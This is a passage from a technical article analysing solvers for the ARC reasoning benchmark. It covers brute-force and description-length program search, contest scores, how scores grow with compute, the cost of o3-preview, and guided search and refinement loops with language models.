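Only Icecuber and ARGA attempted the same tasks. Icecuber went through about 2.25 million distinct pieces before it found a solution, roughly three hundred times as many states as ARGA, and a larger share of its fits were wrong, as the calculation above would suggest. However, ARGA's language is also built around objects, which suits these tasks, so the number of candidates may not fully explain the difference.

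### Choosing by description length

Solvers need some way to decide which fitting program to trust, and the usual preference is for the simplest. The minimum description length (MDL) principle makes this precise. Imagine sending the example outputs to somebody who already has the inputs and knows the language. The message could consist of a program, followed by a list of corrections for the cells that the program gets wrong. The best program is the one that makes the whole message shortest:

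total length = *L*(program) + *L*(corrections, given the program)

The lengths of the program and its list of corrections are both measured in bits. A very short program that gets many cells wrong needs a long list of corrections, while a program with a special case for every example needs no corrections but is itself long.

Suppose the first example has a two-cell and a five-cell grey bar on a 10 by 10 grid, and the five-cell bar turns red. In the second example, the bars have three and six cells, and the six-cell bar turns red. The test input has bars of four and eight cells. Assume it takes 7 bits to name an operation, 5 bits to name a size, 3.3 bits to name a colour, and 10 bits to correct a cell by giving its position and colour.

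| Program | Program length | Corrections | Total | Answer to the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the largest object; make it red | 17 bits | 0 | 17 bits | The eight-cell bar turns red |
| Make five-cell objects red; make six-cell objects red | 45 bits | 0 | 45 bits | Nothing changes |
| Return the input unchanged | 7 bits | 110 bits | 117 bits | Nothing changes |

Two of these programs fit both examples but give different outputs for the test input. The one about the largest object is 28 bits shorter, so MDL selects it. A third example with a seven-cell bar would widen the gap by about 22 bits, because the program that lists sizes would need another clause and the other would stay the same length.

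The rule can't choose between programs of equal length. If the bigger bar were also further left in both examples, "make the leftmost object red" would take 17 bits too. A solver allowed more than one guess can submit both programs' answers, so a method's score depends partly on how many guesses it gets.

The lengths also depend on the language. If the language had no operation for finding the largest object, the intended program would have to compare sizes step by step and might be longer than the list of sizes, in which case MDL would choose the wrong program. In practice, MDL favors whatever the language's designer made easy to express. This is one way to understand Chollet's warning against trusting the simplest program.

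A search that lists programs from shortest to longest and stops at the first one that fits exactly will always return the shortest exact fit. DreamCoder does roughly this, but the length it assigns to each primitive depends on how often that primitive is likely to be used. Icecuber's ranking also favors simpler programs, using a hand-made formula for complexity.

### Description length as a guide: MADIL

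MADIL, a later version of Sébastien Ferré's object-based method from the previous section, uses description length both to guide the search and to choose a program at the end. Each program has an input model, which breaks the input grid into parts such as a background colour and a list of objects, and an output model, which builds the output grid from those parts. MADIL starts with a pair of models that allow any input and any output. It then tries many small refinements, keeps the one that shortens the total description most, and repeats.

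Listing a 10 by 10 grid cell by cell takes about 332 bits, because specifying one of ten colours takes 3.3 bits. If the grid has the symmetry of a kaleidoscope, a model that uses that symmetry needs to list only one quarter of the cells, which takes 83 bits. This shorter description lets MADIL detect progress before it has found the whole rule. A brute-force search usually can't detect progress, because a useful intermediate grid may differ from the output in size, colours and shapes, as Ferré points out.

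Ferré had to adjust the plain rule in two ways. First, he multiplies the length of the data by 100, which allows more complex models, because the few examples stand in for all the other grids that a model should cover. In a test on 71 tasks that some version of MADIL had solved, removing this factor lost six tasks, while reducing it to 10 lost none. Second, he gives the inputs and outputs equal weight, because otherwise the search ignores outputs that are much smaller than the inputs.

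On the 400 public evaluation tasks, MADIL found a program that fitted all the examples for 69, and 57 of those programs were also right on the test. It found 54 of the 69 on its first path through the search. It considered an average of only 45 models on these 69 tasks, counting intermediate ones, and an average of 177 over all 400 tasks, with a budget of three minutes. Each model takes much more work than one of Icecuber's pieces, though.

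MADIL's correct programs contained between 3 and 46 symbols, with an average of 15. Ferré concludes that a brute-force search of the same language would have to reach a depth of up to 46, whereas existing searches stop at three or four. This is true of MADIL's language, but we can infer little from it about brute force in a language designed for such a search. Ferré also ran Icecuber on these tasks, and it solved 43 of the 59 that MADIL got right. (Two of the 59 came from models that fitted only some of the examples.) Icecuber's short chains and stacker were therefore enough for most of the tasks that MADIL solved with longer programs. Icecuber solved 117 tasks in all, about twice as many as MADIL.

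Ferré found that the main cause of MADIL's false fits on the training tasks was contrived expressions that happened to compensate for a wrong division of the grid into parts. Since MDL should penalise such expressions heavily, he takes their survival as a sign that the lengths he assigned to expressions, and perhaps the weight on the data, need revising.

*First Steps of an Approach to the ARC Challenge* (Ferré, 2021) reports that the first versions of MADIL went from solving 5 of the 400 training tasks to solving 29 in a year. The 2025 paper reports 32.1% on the training tasks, 15.1% on the public evaluation tasks and 7% on the private set.

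Ferré never looked at the evaluation tasks while designing MADIL, so its drop from 15.1% to 7% must come from harder private tasks or the contest's limits. These could also explain part of the gap between Icecuber's public and private scores. The size of that gap is uncertain, because the number of guesses, the run time and the search settings can all affect how many tasks Icecuber solves. It solved 160 evaluation tasks in Bober-Irizar and Banerjee's run and 117 in Ferré's. Both points weaken the suspicion, raised in the previous section, that Icecuber's public score came largely from the tasks Wind had solved by hand.

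### Contest scores from 2020 to 2023

More than 900 teams entered the 2020 contest. Icecuber won with 20.6% on the private set, or about 21 of the 100 hidden tasks. According to an entrant's account published by Weights & Biases, the organisers had been confident that nobody would solve more than 20 of them. That entrant's solver, which ran a simple search over programs in a small language, solved 20 training tasks but only one hidden task.

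The same account criticises the contest for having no second hidden set for the final ranking. Entrants could see their scores on all 100 hidden tasks as they worked, so they could keep only the changes that raised the score. They could also guess what the hidden tasks might involve, write code for the guess and see whether the score changed. This probably made the 2020 results somewhat better than they would have been on fresh tasks.

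Michael Hodel, who wrote arc-dsl, won the next contest, the 2022 ARCathon, by searching over programs in a domain-specific language. Ferré reports his score as only 6%. By 2023, two very different methods had achieved the best scores on the private set, about 30%.

One approach was to combine existing solvers. Phil Dhingra combined the programs that had come first and third in 2020, and the result solved 29 hidden tasks. Ensembles by Hodel and by Mehran Kazeminia each solved 31.

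The other method was deep learning. *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (2025) describes training a neural network further on each new task's examples before it answers, an approach that helped win first place in the 2023 ARCathon. Ferré credits that year's 30% result to this line of work, so the rise from 20% to 30% should not be attributed to brute-force search alone.

| Year | Entry | Private set | Method |
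|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Icecuber | 20.6% | One brute-force search with stacking |
| 2020 | All entries pooled | 49% | A task counts if any entry solved it |
| 2022 | Hodel's winning entry | 6% | Hand-written language and search |
| By 2023 | Ensembles | 29–31% | Several earlier solvers combined |
| 2023 | ARCathon first place | about 30% | Neural network trained further on each task |

### What the pooled 49% measures

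Chollet and colleagues' figure of 49% for 2020 is the share of hidden tasks that at least one entry solved. No single program achieved it. The winner scored less than half of that, and a program that simply joined all the entries together would probably also have scored below 49%. The figure therefore probably overstates what brute force could already do in 2020, although it is sometimes taken as a measure of that.

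Pooling teams' guesses removes the need to choose among them. If 900 teams submit three guesses each, a task can receive up to 2,700 guesses, and it counts as solved if any of them is right. The organisers can recognise the right guess because they have the answers, but a single solver would have to pick its three guesses without them. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee faced this problem when they combined Icecuber with DreamCoder and the language model GPT-4, using a weighted vote to select three answers. The combination solved 228 training tasks, compared with 209 for Icecuber alone, but on the evaluation tasks the total rose only from 160 to 161.

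Pooling also combines the teams' languages without anyone having to search the combined language. Each team searched its own functions, and together they used the computing time of hundreds of entries. If the best teams' functions, put into one language, came to 700 choices per step, a search of all four-step chains would have about 240 billion to try, nearly 600 times as many as Icecuber. A solver could instead run the separate searches one after another, but it would need the time for all of them, and each would add its own false fits.

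The contest's feedback also affected the pooled figure. Many teams adjusted their programs to the same visible score, so some tasks may have been solved by lucky guesses that would not have worked on similar tasks.

Apart from any lucky hits, the 49% means that for nearly half the hidden tasks, at least one team's language had functions close enough to the rule for a short search to find an answer. For the other half, none of the 900 teams had both a suitable language and a search that could reach the solution. By 2024, the best single brute-force entry reached 40%, most of what the whole field had achieved together four years earlier.

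## How scores grow with compute

Chollet compared o1 to brute-force search because both scores rise by a roughly constant number of points with each doubling of compute. For brute force, this pattern follows from the extra compute needed to find longer programs, but only if the solutions are spread over program lengths in a particular way.

### Where the logarithm comes from

Suppose that each extra step multiplies the number of candidate programs by *b*. A search to depth *d* must then test about *b<sup>d</sup>* candidates, so a budget of *N* candidates reaches a depth of

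*d* = log *N* / log *b*

To double the depth, the search has to square its budget.

How the score responds depends on the tasks. Say the language has correct programs for a share *C* of them (its coverage), with lengths spread evenly from one step to *D* steps. Each extra step of depth then solves another *C*/*D* of the tasks, which gives

score = *C* × log *N* / (*D* × log *b*)

The score rises in a straight line when plotted against log *N*. The line ends when the search reaches depth *D*, because the score can't rise above the coverage.

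This example assumes *b* = 100, which lies between Icecuber's 142 choices per step and its effective 56 after merging duplicates. It also assumes 64% coverage and a longest solution of eight steps. If the solvable tasks are spread evenly across solution lengths, each extra step adds 8 points and multiplies the compute by 100, which is 6.6 doublings, so each doubling adds 1.2 points. The table compares this even spread with two others. In the "mostly short" column, half of the solvable tasks need one step, a quarter need two, an eighth need three, and so on. The "mostly long" column reverses that order.

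| Depth | Candidates | Time at a million per second | Even spread | Mostly short | Mostly long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10<sup>4</sup> | 0.01 seconds | 16% | 48% | 1% |
| 4 | 10<sup>8</sup> | 100 seconds | 32% | 60% | 4% |
| 6 | 10<sup>12</sup> | 12 days | 48% | 63% | 16% |
| 8 | 10<sup>16</sup> | 300 years | 64% | 64% | 64% |

The curve is a straight line only when solution lengths are evenly spread. If most solutions are short, it flattens early, and if most are long, it stays near zero and then rises sharply. Someone who stopped the search at depth four would judge these three languages very differently, even though they all cover the same share of tasks.

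Even the straight line is an idealisation. For a single value of *b*, the real curve would look like a staircase with rounded steps. Half the programs of a given length are searched in the last doubling of compute before the search completes that length, so about half of each step's gain should arrive in that doubling. Averaging over tasks smooths the curve, because grids with more colours and objects usually offer more choices per step, so the search completes each depth at different budgets for different tasks.

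### Few people have measured the curve

Running Icecuber at depths of two, three and four would show how its score grows with compute. Nobody seems to have published that comparison, so its record provides only one point on the curve, which isn't enough to estimate a slope.

Ferré's timing of MADIL, his solver guided by description length, is the closest thing to a measured curve. MADIL found a fitting program for 69 public evaluation tasks within its three-minute limit, and it found 80% of those, or about 55, in the first 20 seconds. Going from 20 seconds to three minutes is a little over three doublings of the time and added the other 14 tasks, or about four per doubling.

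At that rate, the first 55 tasks would have needed more than twelve doublings, and MADIL would have had to start solving tasks within a few thousandths of a second. But it needs about a second to consider one model, so the curve must have been steeper at the start and flattened later, as in the "mostly short" column. This is only one solver, however, and its search is heavily guided.

Comparing different methods at different budgets is even less informative. The 2024 ARC Prize contest gave entrants on Kaggle the equivalent of about $10 of compute, while a second leaderboard allowed up to $10,000 in fees for commercial models. Chollet and colleagues report top scores of 55.5% on the first and 53.6% on the second, so a thousandfold larger budget, or about ten doublings, came with no gain. The two leaderboards used different hidden tasks and different methods, so this doesn't refute logarithmic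 gains within one method, but it does show that budget is a poor predictor of score when the method varies.

### From 49% to human level

The 49% that the 2020 entries solved between them is a poor starting point for extrapolation, because it came from many searches in many languages and has no single depth. Icecuber is a better one because its chains were limited to four steps. It scored 20.6%, or about 5 points per step, with some help from its stacker.

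The best single brute-force entry so far, by Agnis Liukis under the team name alijs, scored 40%. If it also searched about four steps deep, which is only a guess, its language gained about 10 points per step. The next table extends both rates linearly, assuming that each step multiplies the number of candidates by 56 and that a computer tests a million candidates per second.

| Target | At 5 points per step | At 10 points per step |
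|---|---|---|
| 60% (average online worker, public evaluation tasks) | 12 steps, 30 million years per task | 6 steps, 9 hours per task |
| 85% (target of the 2024 contest) | 17 steps, 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> years | 9 steps, 170 years |
| 97% (lower-scoring of the two private-set testers) | 20 steps, 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> years | 10 steps, 10,000 years |

A language that gains twice as many points for each step up in compute saves more time than any foreseeable computer could. Chollet's claim therefore depends almost entirely on its condition that the search has the right domain-specific language (DSL). With a language like the second one, brute force seems able to reach the average online worker's score, but not the scores of careful human testers.

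The table is also generous to brute force in three ways:

- It assumes that the remaining solutions are spread evenly over greater depths. A designer usually writes primitives for the commonest patterns first, so the remaining tasks may need much longer programs, or have none in the language.
- It assumes the language covers the target share of tasks, although designers keep languages for search small, as *NSA* (2025), a paper on a solver that combines neural networks with search, points out.
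- It ignores wrong programs that fit the examples by accident.

No single brute-force system has reached human level on hidden tasks, even if human level means only the average online worker's 60%. According to ARC Prize, a large ensemble of low-compute Kaggle entries could score 81% on the private set by the end of 2024. That is well above the 49%, but many of the strongest entries that year used neural networks trained further on each task.

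Chollet and colleagues also estimated, by extrapolation, that a solver could reach 85% by generating, testing and debugging about 100 million programs per task, at a total cost of several million dollars for 100 tasks. The language model GPT-4o writes that solver's Python programs, so the estimate applies to learned guesses combined with many trials. It doesn't support the claim that crude enumeration would be enough.

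### The o3 test of December 2024

The best-known data on ARC and compute come from ARC Prize's December 2024 test of an early version of the reasoning model o3, now usually called o3-preview. ARC Prize tested it at two levels of compute that OpenAI had specified, which differed in the number of samples (independent attempts) per task. The results below are for the 100 semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1. Tokens are the word fragments and symbols that a language model reads and writes.

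| | Low compute | High compute |
|---|---|---|
| Samples per task | 6 | 1,024 |
| Tokens per task | 335,000 | 57 million |
| Tokens per sample | 56,000 | 56,000 |
| Minutes per task | 1.3 | 13.8 |
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |

ARC Prize puts the difference in compute at a factor of roughly 172, or 7.4 doublings. The score rose by 11.8 points, so each doubling added 1.6 points on average. On the 400 public evaluation tasks, the larger run used about 86 times as many tokens as the smaller one, and the score rose from 82.8% to 91.5%, or 1.4 points per doubling.

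These slopes are rough estimates. Any two points lie on a straight line, so the test can't show whether the gains were logarithmic. With only 100 tasks, each score could easily have been three or four points higher or lower on a different set of equally hard tasks. OpenAI had trained the model on 75% of the public training tasks, which may have raised both scores but can't by itself explain the difference between them.

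The dollar figures for the same work are less stable than the token counts because the assumed price has changed. The first published cost was about $20 per task at low compute. ARC Prize gave no cost for high compute, but multiplying the low-compute cost by 172 gave an estimate of about $3,460 per task. The programmer Simon Willison made a similar estimate of about $1.15 million for a whole run. In spring 2025, ARC Prize switched to the prices of another OpenAI model, o1-pro, and Gülen (2025) reported that the high-compute estimate had risen to about $30,000 per task. Since December 2025, ARC Prize has used the price of o3-pro, $80 per million tokens, which gives $26 per task at low compute and $4,560 at high compute.

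If o3-preview's score had kept rising by 1.6 points per doubling of compute, reaching 98.5% would have taken another seven doublings and cost more than half a million dollars per task. Developers reached that score without running o3-preview for longer. ARC Prize's *Results*, a table of scores up to 20 November 2026, lists 98.5% for ten entries, including Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

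### What happened to the cost

The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model from the preview. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that OpenAI had not trained it directly on ARC tasks and did not offer as much test-time compute as the preview had used. It scored 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. By June it had scored 60.8% at the high setting, at $0.50 per task, according to ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner*.

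Scores then rose while costs stayed near 50 cents. The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI* reports 65.7% for GPT-5, and *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025) reports 75% for Gemini 3 Pro. In early 2026, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) listed several models above 90%, at about $2 to $12 per task. ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* (2026) reports the cheapest match for o3-preview's top score, 89.0% for two cents.

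| When | Model | ARC-AGI-1, semi-private | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3-preview, 6 samples | 75.7% | $26 |
| December 2024 | o3-preview, 1,024 samples | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| June 2025 | o3, high | 60.8% | $0.50 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 65.7% | $0.51 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | $0.49 |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | $11.64 |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.0% | $1.88 |
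| July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731, max | 89.0% | $0.02 |

The cost fell from $4,560 to two cents in 19 months, a factor of about 228,000. That figure overstates the progress, because the high-compute test showed what o3-preview could do with almost no limit on spending. Vahdati and colleagues say the earlier 390-fold fall from o3 to GPT-5.2 Pro also "largely reflects reduced test-time parallelism", meaning that the newer model ran far fewer samples side by side. A fairer comparison starts from o3-preview's low-compute setting. DeepSeek's model beat that score by 13 points at less than a thousandth of the cost.

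Cheaper computing can't explain a fall this large. At high compute, o3-preview used 57 million tokens per task. For two cents to buy that many, the price would have to be about a thirtieth of a cent per million tokens, compared with $80 for o3-pro. Even if the price had fallen a thousandfold, to eight cents per million, two cents would buy only 250,000 tokens, enough for between four and five of o3-preview's 1,024 samples.

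The newer model's 250,000 tokens would hold only about 12,500 candidate rules even if it did nothing but list rules of 20 tokens each, while Icecuber goes through as many as ten million pieces. So the newer model almost certainly reaches a similar score with far fewer attempts, and each attempt must be much more likely to succeed. If ARC scores came mainly from the number of trials, a model that made so few would do badly.

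But a model might guess better because its training has made most of the hidden rules familiar, rather than because it reasons better about unfamiliar ones. The public ARC tasks have been online since 2019, and developers can generate any number of similar puzzles for training.

### Other methods with the same curve

Several methods that do not enumerate programs can also gain a roughly constant number of points per doubling. The simplest is repeated sampling. If a model gets a task right with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one right answer in *k* attempts is

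1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

The chance of solving a task at least once in *k* independent attempts passes 60% when *k* reaches about 1/*p*, where *p* is the chance of success on each attempt. If ten equal groups of tasks have success probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on down to 1/1,024, each doubling of *k* brings roughly one more group within reach, so the score rises in a nearly straight line against log *k*. This requires only that the tasks' difficulties are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so it can happen even if the model repeats the same mistake hundreds of times. For brute-force search, the corresponding condition is that program lengths are spread evenly.

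Ryan Greenblatt likewise reported "clear scaling laws" for extra compute in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*. His solver used GPT-4o to generate thousands of Python programs per task.

The o3-preview test fits this account well. Its samples had the same average length at both settings, so the extra 11.8 points came from making more attempts and choosing among them, not from longer reasoning in each attempt. ARC Prize's 2025 comparison of reasoning systems treats the number of samples as a second way of adding compute, separate from the amount of reasoning in each attempt. The slope between the two settings provides almost no information about what happened inside a single sample.

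Repeated sampling helps only if the solver can pick out the right answer. In *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*, Melanie Mitchell describes how ARC solvers built on language models generate many candidates and choose two by voting or other means. Suppose 20% of a model's samples give the right grid, 30% give one wrong grid, 25% give another, and the rest are scattered. With six samples, the right grid may well be in the top two by luck. With 1,024, the chance is only about 1%, because the counts settle close to the true percentages. More votes help on tasks where the right answer is one of the model's two most common answers, and hurt on tasks like this one. The score from voting eventually levels off, even if the candidates include the right answer for nearly every task.

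Longer reasoning within one attempt can also raise scores. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3, Score* gives the results of one model at four reasoning settings on ARC-AGI-1:

| Setting | Score | Cost per task | Points gained per doubling of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 88.0% | $0.67 | – |
| Medium | 91.5% | $0.91 | 7.9 |
| High | 92.0% | $1.04 | 2.6 |
| Max | 92.5% | $2.33 | 0.4 |

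The gains shrink quickly instead of following a straight line, and ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes such flattening as typical when a model's reasoning time increases. Half a point is only half a task here, so the last two rates are very uncertain, and a model that starts at 88% has little room to improve. Still, the curves for longer reasoning often aren't logarithmic, which matters if the inference from compute to search depends on the o-series and its successors having logarithmic curves.

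More thinking time doesn't help every model equally. In ARC Prize's 2024 tests, o1-preview averaged 4.2 minutes per task and scored 21.2% on the public evaluation set. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an ordinary language model, took 0.3 minutes per task and scored 21%.

How long a model takes to answer also doesn't show whether it is searching by brute force. When ARC Prize tested the released o3, its faster answers were more often right, and its wrong answers tended to use more tokens. A brute-force solver would show the same pattern, because it finds short programs early and uses its whole compute budget on each task it can't solve. So would a person who struggles with hard puzzles for a long time before giving up.

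Hanley and colleagues give a more direct reason not to infer the mechanism from the curve. They describe two open projects similar to o1. One used explicit search while generating its answers. The other reached comparable results without search, after its developers tried it and couldn't make it work. Hanley and colleagues suggest that guided search may not yet be much better than training a network for longer, in which case both would follow similar logarithmic laws.

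Enumeration, unlike these other methods, predicts that solution time should grow by a roughly constant factor with each step in a task's shortest program, whether or not the rule is familiar. For a model that relies on learned guesses, a long but familiar rule should instead be easy and a short but strange one hard. A curve of average score against total compute can't separate these cases. Researchers would need each task's solution time and rule length, along with some measure of how often similar rules appeared in the model's training.

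## Replacing blind trial with learned guesses

Brute-force search treats every program of a given length as equally likely to work. Guided search uses a model, usually a neural network trained on other tasks, to propose the most promising programs first.

Suppose each proposal is correct with probability *p*. A search that draws proposals independently needs 1/*p* of them on average. A search that goes through the programs in order of probability never needs more than 1/*p*, because the probabilities add up to one and so at most 1/*p* programs can have a probability as high as *p*. The value of the guidance, in bits, is

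guidance = log<sub>2</sub>(blind candidates / guided candidates)

One bit halves the number of candidates, and ten bits divide it by about a thousand. The number of bits can also be negative, because a model that has learned to favor the wrong kind of rule may rank the right program lower than chance would. If *p* is zero, no amount of search will find the right program.

### One task in bits

*Towards Efficient Neurally-Guided Program Induction for ARC-AGI* (Ouellette, 2024) describes GridCoder, the solver whose language covers only 29 of the 400 public evaluation tasks. GridCoder uses a neural network with 452 million parameters, which takes the input and output grids of an example and generates a program as a sequence of tokens, assigning a probability to every possible token at each position. GridCoder averages these probabilities over a few runs and builds every program that can be made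 from the likelier tokens. It then tests the programs on the examples, starting with the one whose token probabilities have the largest product.

In one task, the output is four copies of the input side by side, with the first and third copies mirrored. Four of the correct program's ten tokens choose what to do to each copy, and the other six join the copies in a row. The network gave each of the six joining tokens a probability of 99% or more, but gave the other four only 17%, 43%, 33% and 31%. Multiplying all ten gives about a 0.7% chance of proposing the correct program, or one in 141.

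A blind search would have 77 tokens to choose from at every place, since the language has 74 primitives and three special tokens.

| Part of the program | Blind candidates | Guided proposals (1/*p*) | Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four tokens for the copies | 35 million | 134 | 18.0 bits |
| Six tokens that join them | 208 billion | about 1 | 37.5 bits |
| Whole program | 7 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 141 | 55.5 bits |

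The network's most probable program mirrors only the third copy, so the network would fail this task with only one guess. But by Ouellette's rounded figures, only 20 programs are more probable than the correct one, so a search in order of probability would find it on about the 21st test.

The 55.5 bits overstate the network's contribution, because most strings of ten tokens are not legal programs and a reasonable blind search would skip them. If the blind search had a built-in way to join the copies and only six transformations to try on each, it would have 1,296 candidates to search. The network's guidance would then contribute about 3 bits, so any such figure depends on what is built into the blind search used for comparison.

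### The network with and without search

Ouellette compared several ways of searching the same language, with 15 minutes per task.

| Method | Solved, of the 29 possible tasks | Share of all 400 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 4 | 1% |
| Step by step towards the target, judged by a trained network | 11 | 2.75% |
| Step by step towards the target, judged by matching cells | 13 | 3.25% |
| Network with GridCoder's search | 23 | 5.75% |

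Adding search made the program-writing network almost six times as successful. The two step-by-step methods, which don't use that network, apply every primitive to the current grid, keep the result that looks most like the target, and repeat. They tended to fail on programs longer than five or six primitives.

Guidance also made it possible to enlarge the language without adding much solving time. Ouellette added 24 primitives and retrained the network, which raised the score to 8.25% while the average solving time rose only from 4.7 to 5.7 seconds. With the same additions, a blind search would have faced about seven times as many candidate programs of seven primitives. However, the largest version solved only 1% of the hidden tasks.

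GridCoder did worst on programs with an unfamiliar structure. For example, its training tasks included rows of two to four copies but never five, and it failed a task that needed five. Ouellette tried it on ten tasks whose structure did not occur in the training data, and it solved one. The network assigned the necessary tokens probabilities close to zero, so 1/*p* was far too large for the search. Ouellette expects this problem to persist with further training on the same kinds of task, because a network trained on only one structure for a given kind of grid will assign that structure nearly all the probability.

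He then let GridCoder restart from the grids its failed programs had produced, and it solved eight of the ten tasks. He was simulating a method he had not yet built, and he had made up nine of the tasks himself, but the result suggests that two familiar steps in a row can often replace one unfamiliar program.

### Thousands of Python programs per task

In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research replaced the special-purpose language with Python and the specially trained network with GPT-4o. His system had GPT-4o write about 8,000 programs per task and kept those that reproduced the examples. It solved 50% of the public evaluation tasks it attempted. It scored 43% on the semi-private tasks, according to Jeremy Berman's *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5*.

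In the comments on Redwood Research's blog, Greenblatt reported a score of 26% on test tasks with 128 samples. The score rose to 50% with 8,000 samples, a gain of about four points for each of the roughly six doublings. One commenter estimated three points per doubling, which would give 44%. The lower figure could be the better estimate of the effect of sampling alone, because the two runs may have differed in other ways. An updated version scored 36% with about 256 samples.

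One reader called the method "fancier brute forcing", and another said that 5,000 programs per solution looked more like luck than reasoning. Greenblatt answered that the method was very far from brute force, because randomly sampling from all possible programs would not work nearly as well. He accepted that people consciously consider fewer candidates, but thought this was a difference of degree.

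He is clearly right that the method isn't brute force, but it is harder to say how many bits GPT-4o's guidance contributed. Picking one program out of 8,000 takes 13 bits, while specifying a typical solution in Hodel's arc-dsl, an 18-step chain of primitives, takes about 130. The 117-bit difference reflects both the model's guidance and the change of language, because GPT-4o was writing Python, and the same rule can be short in one language and long in the other.

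Chollet and colleagues found that guided and brute-force program search scored about equally in 2024. Greenblatt's guided search scored 43% on the semi-private tasks, and the best single brute-force entry scored 40% on the private ones.

A guided proposal takes much more compute than a blind one. If each proposal takes compute *c* and has probability *p* of solving the puzzle, finding a solution takes about *c*/*p*, so guidance saves compute only if it raises *p* by a larger factor than it raises *c*. A brute-force solver that tests a million candidates per second gets through ten million in ten seconds. GPT-4o would have to write 800 programs per second to finish 8,000 in the same time.

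### Refinement loops

Greenblatt's basic method discards most of the information a failed program provides. In a refinement loop, the model revises its program after seeing what went wrong when it ran. Berman's 2024 system, which evolved solutions this way with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 53.6% on 100 semi-private tasks, according to ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). A team from MIT and Cornell scored 47.5%.

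A loop can save many proposals. Suppose a solution has two parts, and the model gets each right once in a hundred tries. It would need about 10,000 proposals to get both right at once. If the system can recognise a correct first part and keep it, the model needs about 100 tries for each part, or 200 in all. The saving depends on knowing which attempts to keep. A program that passes two of three examples may be one small fix away from the solution, or it may use a rule that will never work.

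SOAR, which Julien Pourcel and colleagues presented in 2025, also improves the model that writes the programs. It works in rounds:

1. A language model writes many Python programs for each task, and SOAR runs them on the examples.
2. The model revises unsuccessful programs after seeing the grids they produced.
3. SOAR turns the attempts into training data. A program that fails its own task is still a correct solution to another task, the one whose outputs are the grids it actually produced.
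4. SOAR trains the model on these pairs of task and program, for both writing and revising, and starts the next round.

For example, a program might move the red object down four squares when it should have moved it until it touched the blue one. SOAR can pair that program with examples in which the object does move down four squares, which turns the failed attempt into correct training data. DreamCoder's library, by contrast, grows only from solved tasks. According to ARC Prize, SOAR raised open models to as much as 52% on ARC-AGI-1 without a hand-written language or a collection of human solutions. Each round of training raises *p* in the formula before the next search begins.

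Imbue's loop improves the code without changing the model, and it chooses which programs to revise partly by how well they performed. On ARC-AGI-2's public evaluation set, the loop multiplied Kimi K2.5's score by 2.8 and the stronger Gemini 3 Flash's score by 1.8.

Other designs change what the loop works on. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (Moghe and Chin, 2026) separates finding the pattern from writing the program, using a cheap model with extended reasoning switched off. Berman replaced Python with English in *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*, so his system evolves written instructions. English can express a vague visual idea that would be awkward to code, but a language model has to carry out the instructions, and its mistakes can make a correct rule look wrong.

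Agents can also learn from each other's attempts. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) let a group of agents share files while working on ARC-AGI-3 games. The group solved as many games as a set of independent agents four times its size, a gain of two bits by the measure above. Park and colleagues also warn that independent agents may do better when compute is limited or there is no clear measure of progress.

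When several programs fit the examples, a loop still has to choose an answer. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) proposes judging whole reasoning traces, the full text leading up to each answer. If two attempts disagree on the test grid, their traces may show that one relied on a coincidence. A vote over the final grids doesn't use that information. But a judge may reward an explanation for sounding convincing, especially if the judge and the solver make the same mistakes.

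### Coding agents on a fixed budget

The limits of the 2026 ARC Prize contest made it hard to draw thousands of samples. A solver had twelve hours for 240 hidden ARC-AGI-2 tasks, on four modest graphics processors (NVIDIA L4s) and without internet access. Nguyen and Trinh (2026), in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, calculate that the open reasoning model Qwen3.8-27B could write about 62,000 tokens per test input within those limits, which is enough for one long attempt but not for a second of the same length.

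*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard, which uses the 120 semi-private tasks. The system runs several copies of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, another open model, as coding agents. Each agent writes, tests and changes a transformation program in its own workspace. Another agent, the refiner, then inspects their solutions and revises the proposed output grids. Separate workspaces stop one agent's early mistake from spreading to the others, while the refiner can still compare their results.

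Much of the work went into making this fit on the hardware. Frieder removed some of the model's specialised subnetworks ("experts"), stored each remaining weight in three bits, and trained the smaller model to imitate the original. A second, faster model drafts tokens for the main one to accept or reject. In each of the contest's two tracks, one of the selected submissions used weights trained further with reinforcement learning. Frieder concludes that the result came from many complementary choices rather than any single component.

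Nguyen and Trinh ran three different models under the same limits and on the same semi-private tasks, which makes a useful comparison.

| System | How it answers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and Trinh, 4-billion-parameter grid model | Predicts the grid directly | 33.06% (mean of five runs) |
| Nguyen and Trinh, Qwen3.8-27B | Reasons, then writes a program as a check | 44.03% |
| Nguyen and Trinh, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Reasons with a tool that checks programs | 56.67% |
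| Frieder, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Several coding agents and a refiner | 87.22% |

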